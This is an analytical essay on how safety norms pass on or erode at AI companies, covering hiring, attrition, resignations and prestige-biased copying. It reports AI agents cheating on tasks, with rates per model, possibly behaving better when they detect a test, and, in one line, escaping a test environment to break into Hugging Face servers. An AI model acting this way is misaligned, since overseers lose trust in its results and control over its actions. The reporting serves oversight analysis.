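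The argument has become topical for AI because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but it applies only in part. Anthropic was never a partnership, and its early staff did not have to sell their shares to the people they trained. Google, Meta and Microsoft had been public companies for years before they trained frontier models, so nothing has changed for their staff. A listing does let employees sell their shares sooner. Staff whose shares are hard to sell have a reason to care what the company will be like in several years, including whether the people they are training now will cause a disaster. That reason weakens once they can sell freely.

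The incentive to teach is weaker still in a large company. A partner in a small firm bears a noticeable part of any damage to its reputation, but one engineer among more than 5,000 employees can't expect her mentoring to affect the share price, which depends on much larger forces. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

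Partners also taught what clients paid for. Teaching caution protects the value of an AI company's shares only if customers or investors reward caution. Anthropic hopes they will. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If that works, veterans have a financial reason to teach recruits to test carefully. If buyers care mostly about price and performance, the same shares give veterans a reason to teach recruits to ship quickly. (Anthropic also has a special class of shares and a trust that are meant to protect its mission from ordinary investors.)

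People may teach caution because they fear what will happen if nobody does, as well as for money. Ivan Vendrov recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that when he joined the company in 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two thirds of his equity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. He was not sure whether the job depended on his answer, and said yes. Someone who has made such a pledge gains less from a rushed launch that lifts the share price, but also loses less if untrained successors ruin the company, so their reasons for teaching have to come mainly from conviction or loyalty to colleagues.

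### How AI companies pass on their norms

Vendrov describes the period from October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people worked on two floors of an office building in San Francisco. He stresses that he is writing from memory about his experience as a junior employee, with a bias towards the more emotional moments. Several scenes show a newcomer learning what his colleagues expect. At lunch, someone said that everyone was there because of existential risk. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some people were there because the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. Another time, the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the meal set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans.

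These lessons were informal, and neither episode concerned a safety test. But in an office of that size, a recruit could hear a founder object to something the day after it happened. He also saw that others had heard it, which is how people come to believe that an expectation is shared. Other lessons were about getting the work done. When Vendrov told his manager that he couldn't work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit in both those and what the company needed, which is closer to mentoring on professional survival than on research or ethics.

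Teaching norms over lunch doesn't scale to thousands of people, and Anthropic now relies more on addressing everybody at once. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that he spends a third or perhaps 40% of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). Every two weeks he speaks to the company for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects ranging from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the staff attend in person or online. Between talks he answers employees' questions and posts his own thoughts on Slack.

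A talk to the whole company avoids the worst problem with apprenticeship at a fast-growing company: each veteran has more and more newcomers to teach. It takes an hour of Amodei's time whether 500 people listen or 5,000. Everyone also hears the same version, so the message doesn't weaken from one cohort to the next, unlike the norm in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment. And because recruits know that their colleagues have heard it too, a talk is an efficient way to convince them that people at the company ought to behave in a certain way.

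The meetings are less effective at convincing recruits that their colleagues do put safety first. If a recruit hears on Monday that safety comes first, and on Thursday watches her team drop a test to meet a deadline, what she saw will probably affect what she does the following week more than what she heard. Relying on one speaker also makes the norm depend on his views. If Amodei changes his mind about what caution requires, or if someone else takes his place, the same meetings could spread a different standard just as quickly.

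The content of such talks matters as much as their reach. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture for a November 2026 article, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. According to the Post, Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, such as that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. None of these beliefs is a cautious practice, and the one about China could even become an argument for haste. One former employee described a pervasive view at the company that, since Anthropic acts responsibly, "it's responsible to acquire more power". Recruits who absorb that view may gain a strong sense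 of mission but no particular commitment to practices such as publishing an embarrassing test result. The Post chose these examples, though, and Amodei may well talk about testing too.

Founders also teach through essays that anyone can read. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes powerful AI as a test of humanity's maturity and warns against thinking about its risks in "a quasi-religious way". Essays like this can raise the share of recruits who already hold a norm when they arrive, because people read them before they apply. Newcomers also learn from them that analysis of the danger is welcome, and perhaps that sounding too alarmed will make them look unserious.

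Written policies reach every employee and remain after the people who wrote them leave, but newcomers learn only the current version from them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped a pledge not to train AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Employees who joined earlier can compare the two versions. Most people hired since then know only the revised version, unless a colleague tells them about the old one.

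Fellowships come closest to a medical residency. Anthropic, for example, pays people from outside the company to spend several months on safety research with mentors from its staff. Unlike people at a talk, fellows can watch an experienced researcher decide what to do about an ambiguous result. But each fellow takes up a lot of mentors' time, and fellowships mostly reach people who have already chosen safety research. The recruits who most need to see a careful researcher at work may be those who build products.

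Teaching cannot easily reproduce what the founders went through. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) compares the company with the institutions built after the first nuclear test. He argues that fear made their founders serious, but that they never solved the problem of succession, and those who followed inherited the offices without the experience. This is an essayist's judgment rather than a historian's finding, but it fits the experiments, in which norms weakened when newcomers' own experience gave them no reason to keep them.

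### When the newcomer is an AI model

All of this assumes that the newcomers are people. Wilmers and colleagues found that AI agents at Anthropic already work several hours for every hour an employee works. When an agent runs an experiment or checks a result, it does work through which a human recruit would once have learned the team's standards. The agent has not been through years of apprenticeship, and its conduct depends mostly on how its developer trained it and on the instructions people give it for the task.

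Using AI models as workers changes how a norm passes from one generation to the next. A company that trains a model to report failed tests honestly can run thousands of copies with the same disposition, so adding copies doesn't dilute the norm as hiring people does. A model also doesn't grow tired of a test that has never caught anything. But a bad disposition spreads just as fully. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas human recruits have different weaknesses, so some will notice what others miss. When the company moves to a new model, it can replace all of these workers in a day. Models of human culture that assume one generation completely replaces another are unrealistic for people, but that assumption is nearly accurate here.

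So a great deal depends on which model a company uses. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI agents in December 2026, in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, it measured how often agents cheated on the tasks they were given:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
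| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so a developer's culture doesn't automatically pass into everything it builds. A team that switched from one to the other to save money could change its standards more in an afternoon than it would through years of hiring.

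Even a low rate of cheating matters when agents do a lot of the work, so someone has to check what they did. Suppose that a safety evaluation has 20 separate tasks and that an agent cheats on each independently, at the rate in the table. The chance that it cheats on at least one is 15% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 81% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures could easily be too high for everyday work, since testers tend to choose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, or they could be too low if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

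Developers have a more direct reason to teach their models well than bankers have to teach juniors. They sell the models, and customers who catch an agent faking its results may switch to another developer. That pressure is weaker when a company keeps a model for its own research, where the only users are an internal team in a hurry. It is also weaker for conduct that customers never see, such as whether an agent reports a worrying result about its own successor.

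Human newcomers may lose their teachers. The banks Morrison and Wilhelm studied had less use for apprenticeship once software could do part of what seniors used to teach, and Anthropic is already giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to juniors. The juniors who remain may ask an AI model for help, since it is always available and veterans are busy. If a recruit asks the AI why her team runs a test that no model has ever failed, the explanation she gets will depend on the people who trained the AI, whom she may never meet.

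## Who is hired and who quits

Teaching only reaches people who join a company and stay. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the movement of people in and out explains much of what observers call an organisation's culture. He described a cycle with three parts:

- Attraction: people apply to organisations whose goals seem to suit them. The founder sets those goals at first.
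- Selection: existing members choose the applicants who seem likely to fit in.
- Attrition: people who find that they don't fit leave sooner than others.

Each turn of the cycle makes the staff more alike, which affects who applies next. Schneider thought this helps a young organisation, because similar people cooperate easily, but becomes dangerous later, when they may all miss the same change outside. In 1998 he and three colleagues examined the personality scores of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation tended to resemble each other. But the scores came from a single point in time, so they can't separate the effects of hiring from those of leaving, and they measure personality rather than norms.

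The cycle can work for or against caution. At a company whose founders feared a catastrophe, an engineer who finds the safety meetings tedious may not fit in. If most of the staff later care more about the product, the person who doesn't fit in may instead be someone who keeps asking for another month of testing.

### When cautious staff leave faster

Suppose a company always has 1,000 employees, and half of them hold a safety norm. Each year, 20% of the employees who hold the norm leave, compared with 10% of the rest. Half of all recruits also hold the norm. In the first year, 100 holders and 50 others leave, and 75 of the 150 recruits are holders, so the number of holders falls from 500 to 475. Holders make up 41% of employees after five years and eventually level off at one third.

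Growth softens the effect, because recruits then make up more of the staff. With the same departure rates, the share settles at these levels:

| Yearly growth | If 50% of recruits hold the norm | If 90% of recruits hold the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| 169% (Anthropic's recent rate) | 48.6% | 89.5% |

Schneider argues that selective departures also affect who joins, since the people who remain conduct the interviews and applicants can see who works there. Without that effect, the departures would hardly matter at Anthropic's pace. Suppose recruits hold the norm exactly as often as the staff who stayed. The ratio of holders to non-holders then shrinks by a ninth every year, because 80% of holders stay, compared with 90% of the others. Starting from one half, the share of holders falls to 36% in five years and 24% in ten, and keeps falling however fast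 the company grows. To prevent this, a company that is losing its cautious staff has to recruit people more cautious than those who remain.

### The culture interview

Anthropic tries to select for commitment to its mission. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons, making its shares worthless. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a script, which may be why other applicants remember a milder version about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was added later, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, suggest that candidates were already getting it in 2025. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has wondered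 whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

The interview could matter a great deal at a company growing this fast. Suppose half of the candidates who reach this stage hold the norm, and 90% of them pass. If only 30% of the others pass, 75% of the people hired will hold the norm. If the others learn what to say and 70% of them pass, the figure drops to 56%. Given Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024, and assuming 90% of veterans hold the norm, 78% of the whole company would hold it in the first case and 62% in the second. With no filter the figure would be 57%, so an interview that most people can fake would raise it by only about five percentage points.

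Candidates have reason to prepare. In *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore (2026) reports that base salaries for staff software engineers range from $320,000 to $405,000 and that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. The coaching covers the hiring process generally, and nobody has reported how much of it concerns the culture interview. But the question about worthless shares has now appeared in the national press, and the answer the company hopes for is easy to guess.

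One applicant wrote on Blind that, when asked whether they would be happy if the shares went to zero, they honestly said no, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If interviewers mark down such replies, they may reject candid people and hire those who are good at pretending. That would hurt a company that needs its staff to report embarrassing test results. But the interview may be subtler than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* says it covers values and ethical dilemmas, and that the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself. A rehearsed answer about the share price wouldn't get someone through a long conversation about the company's mistakes.

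Even a candidate who fakes the answer learns from the question that colleagues are supposed to put safety ahead of the share price. The interview may do more to establish what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation than to screen anyone. But someone who would sincerely accept worthless shares in an emergency could still skip a dull test on an ordinary workday.

Candidates can fake answers more easily than sacrifices. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge to donate equity, which would have put off at least some people who came for the money. The company could hardly demand that pledge from thousands of recruits while competing with Meta, Google and OpenAI to hire them.

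### How many stay, and where the leavers go

*拆解Anthropic* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. It also reports that 8.2 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was 10.6 to 1. These figures match those in the 2025 *State of Talent Report* by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through public data, so they are outside estimates rather than company records.

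Anthropic's two-year retention of 80% means about 11% of its staff leave each year, and OpenAI's 67% means about 18%. On these figures, Anthropic's culture seems to retain people better than OpenAI's. But Huxiu dates the data to 2021–2023, so they don't cover the thousands who have joined since. The early employees also held shares that were multiplying in value, and might have stayed for those alone.

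The ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal because OpenAI and DeepMind were larger. If OpenAI had three times Anthropic's staff, equal appeal would have produced about three moves to Anthropic for every move back. The remaining imbalance is considerable, but it doesn't show that the people who moved were the more cautious ones. They may have moved for better prospects or a calmer workplace.

### What people said when they left

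None of these figures distinguish cautious employees who left from others who left. The best-known evidence about the cautious ones comes from people who publicly explained why they left, beginning with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing resources, according to Lawfare. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Eight more safety researchers had left by late August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

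The departures of February 2026 were more mixed. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Two days later Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would come under pressure to break its promises about them. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treats these exits, together with those of two xAI co-founders, as a sign that people responsible for safety are leaving on ethical grounds. But the co-founders' farewells were friendly, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew also reports that OpenAI had dissolved its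 seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said its work was wrapping up, and in January had fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company accused Beiermeister of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Like Hitzig, she objected to a particular business decision rather than to the pace of development.

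Jacob Coxon's objection was much broader. He trained models at OpenAI for most of three years, then moved to Anthropic and left after four months. On 8 September he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but felt locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two of his senior colleagues publicly supported parts of what he said.

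Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead to cut corners (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). So his resignation is evidence about the incentives he saw, not evidence that the company skipped any test. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an opportunist, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. He worked on making models more capable, and a cautious colleague may be harder to replace there than on a safety team.

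David Robinson, another critic, worked much closer to the release process. He had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error", that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, where a single human mistake shouldn't be able to cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports, citing the essay, that after three and a half years Robinson was among the company's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring would produce that result even if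 few people left, but when tenures are this short, a single resignation can remove an unusually large part of a company's institutional memory.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employers also decide who leaves. News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent non-profit evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine the incident.

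When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what each researcher did.

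The researchers' accounts are more specific. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets them out:

| Researcher | What they say about the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company gave her access for recruiting and didn't act on her request to remove it |
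| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged the company to keep external auditors inside the organisation and said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

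Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, and both sides could be partly right. An employee who deals with an outside evaluator has many more chances to break a rule about sensitive information than a colleague who never talks to outsiders. A company that enforced such rules strictly would therefore lose more of the people who keep evaluators informed, even if it had no hostility to safety. It could limit the damage by telling staff exactly which act broke the rule, because those who don't know will probably avoid much more than the rule forbids.

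### Leaving as a loss and as a warning

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railway, which lost its most demanding customers to lorries and so faced less pressure to improve.

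On this reading, resignations leave AI companies in the hands of people who care less about safety. But some of those who left had achieved little by raising concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, recalls that its leaders were good at listening to concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. His account comes from *New York Magazine* interviews with eight former AI company employees, summarised by the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI lost little internal pressure when he resigned, because his objections were already having no effect.

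Resigning can also bring a researcher's objections a larger audience than they would have inside the company. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Hirschman noted that people can't fully exit from some harms, such as a decline in public schools, because they still live with the consequences. A researcher who expects a catastrophe is in the same position, and so has good reason to keep arguing after leaving.

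Some people who quit AI companies go on to work at organisations that check those companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which promotes independent auditing. But outside evaluators still need informed people inside the companies who will talk to them. If every cautious employee left to become an auditor, the auditors would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to show them.

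Departures have led to at least one change. OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and after the requirement became public in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. This lowered the financial risk of speaking out and cost OpenAI little. Halting a profitable model would cost far more, and no resignation has led a company to do that. Hirschman argued that complaints work best when backed by a credible threat to leave, and such a threat is effective mainly when the company would struggle to replace the person making it.

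Famous departures are a poor guide to how quickly cautious people are leaving. A company with 5,000 employees and 11% annual turnover loses about 550 people a year, nearly all without a viral post. Journalists have good reason to cover a safety researcher who quits and warns of extinction, but none to cover one who stays or a salesman who leaves for a better offer. Sharma and Coxon together amount to less than 0.04% of Anthropic's September 2026 headcount. Their departures could matter because of their positions or the attention they drew, but losing two people directly changes the share of staff who hold a norm by a negligible amount.

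Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left within several months, which is the closest available figure to a departure rate for cautious staff. If this is accurate, they were leaving at well over twice the company-wide rate of about 18% a year implied by the retention figures. But it is one critic's count of a small group during an unusually turbulent year. A better estimate would compare yearly departures from safety teams with those from other technical teams at the same company, and no frontier developer publishes those numbers.

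When one company loses safety researchers, another may gain them. Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, another safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, all went to Anthropic, though Schulman and Wu have since moved on. Such moves don't change the share of cautious people in the industry, but they make one company more careful and another less so. That could raise the overall danger, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

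### How financial firms rehire offenders

Financial advisers are a well-measured example of people sorting themselves between strict and lax employers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, tracked about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals for cause. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% did. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

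Firms did punish misconduct, but other firms undid part of the punishment:

| Over the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the firm | 52% | 81% |
| Left the firm | 48% | 19% |
| Share of leavers who joined another advisory firm | 44% | 52% |
| Still in the industry (calculated from the rows above) | 73% | 91% |

Offenders were far more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs, but only slightly less likely to find new ones after leaving. The firms that hired offenders tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff, and paid less. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that such firms survive because some customers don't check an adviser's record. Misconduct was more common in firms that serve the general public, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents.

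The same mechanism applies to AI developers, though the parallel is loose. Misconduct in the study mostly means harming a client, whereas a researcher who rushes an evaluation may break no rule. If a strict developer dismisses a careless engineer and a laxer rival hires them, the dismissal protects the developer's own norm but does little for the industry's. Financial firms could look up an applicant's disciplinary history in a public register. AI developers have no such register, so even a company determined to hire careful people has to rely on references, reputation and what candidates say about themselves.

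## How prestige decides whom researchers copy

A company can hire and keep careful people and still lose a safety norm if they copy colleagues who don't follow it. Newcomers watch a few admired people closely and barely notice the rest, so what those few do about safety can matter more than what most of the staff believe.

### Why people copy those whom others admire

The most influential account of this behaviour comes from Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*. It is a theory about how human psychology evolved, and Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, set it out in three steps:

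1. People who learn from others do better if they choose good teachers, so they came to rank possible teachers by skill and success.
2. The best teachers attracted many learners, who competed for access by offering help, gifts, public praise and deference in conversation.
3. Newcomers could then see who received this deference and treat it as a sign of skill, without having to judge the skill for themselves.

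The third step saves effort, but it means that learners rely on other people's judgment, and those people may have relied on somebody else's.

Learners also copy more than the skill they admire. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before shooting and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits helps him hunt, so she copies most of them. A new engineer at an AI company who admires a colleague for training a record-breaking model may likewise copy his coding tools, working hours and impatience with safety reviews, though the impatience had nothing to do with the model's success.

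Henrich and Gil-White distinguish dominance, where people defer because of force or the fear of it, from prestige, where they defer by choice. Both kinds of rank exist at frontier developers. A vice-president who can fire people can make a team run a test, while an engineer who manages nobody may have half the company reading her posts.

A norm may last longer if people copy it voluntarily. Henrich and colleagues modelled groups in which each member who cooperates gives something up to benefit everyone. A leader acts first, and each follower copies the leader with a certain probability. Cooperation can spread even in large groups if followers keep the behaviour afterwards, but it never does if they return to their old habits. A team that tests only to please its manager may therefore stop when the manager leaves. But the researchers deliberately left out punishment, so their model can't show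 how long a manager could sustain a norm by enforcing it.

### The arithmetic of unequal influence

Suppose that each person has a weight *w*, which measures how likely colleagues are to choose that person as a model. Let *x* be 1 for someone who holds the norm and 0 for someone who doesn't, so that the average of *x* is *p*. In one round of copying, everyone picks a model with a probability proportional to *w* and adopts that model's position on the norm. The expected new share is

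*p′* = mean of (*w* × *x*) / mean of *w*

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the change:

*p′* − *p* = Cov(*w*, *x*) / mean of *w*

Cov(*w*, *x*) is the covariance between weight and holding the norm. It is positive if influential people hold the norm more often than others, negative if they hold it less often, and zero if there is no difference. The population geneticist George Price published a general version of this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection.

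Suppose a tenth of a company's staff are an elite, each with ten times the weight of an ordinary colleague. *Formalising prestige bias* uses the same proportions in its simulations, though as a simplifying assumption rather than a measurement.

| Group | Share of staff | Weight of each person | Share of all influence | Share holding the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 10% | 10 | 53% | 20% |
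| Everyone else | 90% | 1 | 47% | 80% |

At the start, 74% of the staff hold the norm (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80%). The mean weight is 1.9 and the covariance is −0.486, so one round of copying changes *p* by −0.486 / 1.9, or about −0.26. The share falls from 74% to about 48%, even though nobody joins, leaves or argues against the norm.

With the opposite attitudes, prestige spreads caution just as fast. If 80% of the elite and 20% of everyone else hold the norm, one round raises the company's share from 26% to 52%. The size of the effect depends on how unequal the weights are:

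| Weight of an elite member | Share after one round if the elite is careless (from 74%) | Share after one round if the elite is careful (from 26%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no prestige) | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 30 | 34% | 66% |

The calculation overstates the speed of change, since few people reconsider all their habits at once. If only one person in five copies anybody in a given round, the share in the first example falls from 74% to 69%. But the calculation may understate how far the share eventually falls, because it assumes that the elite copy others too. If the elite never change their minds, the share among everyone else drops from 80% to 48%, 33% and 26% over three rounds, and eventually settles at the elite's 20%.

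A single resignation would not matter much even if the person leaving had ten times an ordinary colleague's influence. If Sharma and Coxon each had that much, they would account for about 0.2% of all the influence at Anthropic. Their departures could noticeably change whom people copy only if influence were far more concentrated than that.

### What the experiments found

*Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi, 2012) reports the first experiment on prestige bias in adults. In it, 113 American students designed virtual arrowheads. Better designs caught more game and earned students more money. Students could adjust a design themselves or copy one of five others, after seeing how long other players had supposedly looked at each one. These players were invented, and the computer chose the viewing times at random.

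Students tended to copy arrowhead designs that others had supposedly viewed for longer, although the effect was statistically clear for only two of the four arrowheads compared with the fifth. When students could also see hunting scores, in the last part of the experiment, viewing times still predicted their choices about as well as the scores did, even though the times were meaningless. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, caution that students had already used viewing times for two rounds before any scores appeared, so they may have kept relying on them out of habit.

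In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had 269 real players answer 100 quiz questions in live groups, with the option of copying someone else's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them earlier in the quiz. Players used prestige to choose whom to copy when they couldn't see scores themselves but the earlier copiers had been able to. When they could see scores directly, they preferred to use those.

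This suggests that people use prestige sensibly. But quiz groups with access to scores or reliable prestige didn't do reliably better than groups without (about 70% of answers correct, against 67%). The three highest scorers in the experiment happened to be in groups where nobody could see scores, and other players copied them only two, three and five times. A careful evaluator at an AI company could also have few imitators if nobody sees the accidents she prevents.

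*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on how people weigh prestige against direct evidence of skill. The 800 participants, in groups of ten, judged whether a picture had more blue or yellow dots. After giving their own answer, they chose a group member to copy. They saw how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each member had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds.

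| Rounds of accuracy shown | Weight on prestige relative to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

People relied on prestige most in groups that had little evidence of skill. Prestige was also least informative in those groups, because earlier copiers had known as little as later ones. Influence became very unequal in all four conditions. Morgan and colleagues estimated that the influence prestige brings rises much faster than prestige itself, so that someone with twice another person's prestige gets nearly seven times as much of that influence.

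If AI researchers behave similarly, they are likely to rely on reputation more when judging safety practices than when judging ways to improve performance. An engineer can check within hours whether a colleague's training method works. But she may wait years to learn whether his decision to skip a test was reasonable, so she has to go by how much others respect him.

### Whether prestige carries over from one subject to another

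Someone famous for building powerful models would affect safety norms most if people copied them on everything. Henrich and Gil-White predicted that prestigious people influence others even outside their own field, but the evidence is mixed.

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one watched by bystanders and the other ignored. The children were more likely to share the preferences of the adult who had been watched. Later descriptions of the study disagree about how widely the effect applied. Henrich and colleagues report that attention to an adult's use of one object made children 13 times as likely to copy her use of another, and four times as likely to copy her food or drink choices. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe the effect as confined to the domain in which the adult had gained attention.

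*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) ran the quiz again with 397 adults and let them choose between kinds of prestige. For a question about art, people most wanted to know who others had copied on art, then who others had copied overall, and then who others had copied on an unrelated subject. They preferred even this last kind of prestige to a random player number. So people prefer an expert in the relevant subject but will follow an expert in another subject if they have no better option.

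Brand and colleagues suggest that someone unfamiliar with science might treat a biologist and a physicist as the same kind of expert. A newcomer to AI could similarly assume that a person who trains excellent models also knows how to test them for danger. This assumption is reasonable because the skills overlap, but it is not always correct.

Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded in 2019 that support for prestige bias, the tendency to copy prestigious people, was mixed. Anthropologists have found few descriptions of people doing this. One study of the Tsimane in Bolivia found no link between men's importance in their village and their knowledge of medicinal plants, though it may have confused prestige with formal office. An experiment found that people liked a quotation no better when they thought a famous person had said it. Prestige may also be a poor guide to whom to copy during rapid change,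 because people may go on admiring skills that have lost their value.

Some of the apparent evidence for prestige bias may not involve a bias. Chellappoo (2021) re-examined two studies and argued that people pursuing their own goals could have behaved the same way. An ambitious engineer may imitate a famous colleague because she wants his approval or his job, whatever she thinks of his methods. The practice spreads either way, but in her case the company could slow it by changing what it rewards.

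### When a star disappears

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar stars who lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published less in the speciality. Researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

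Few of the stars had held posts from which they could block outsiders' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore suspect that outsiders had been reluctant rather than unable to challenge a field's leader. This fits the idea that prestige can maintain a consensus without anyone enforcing it.

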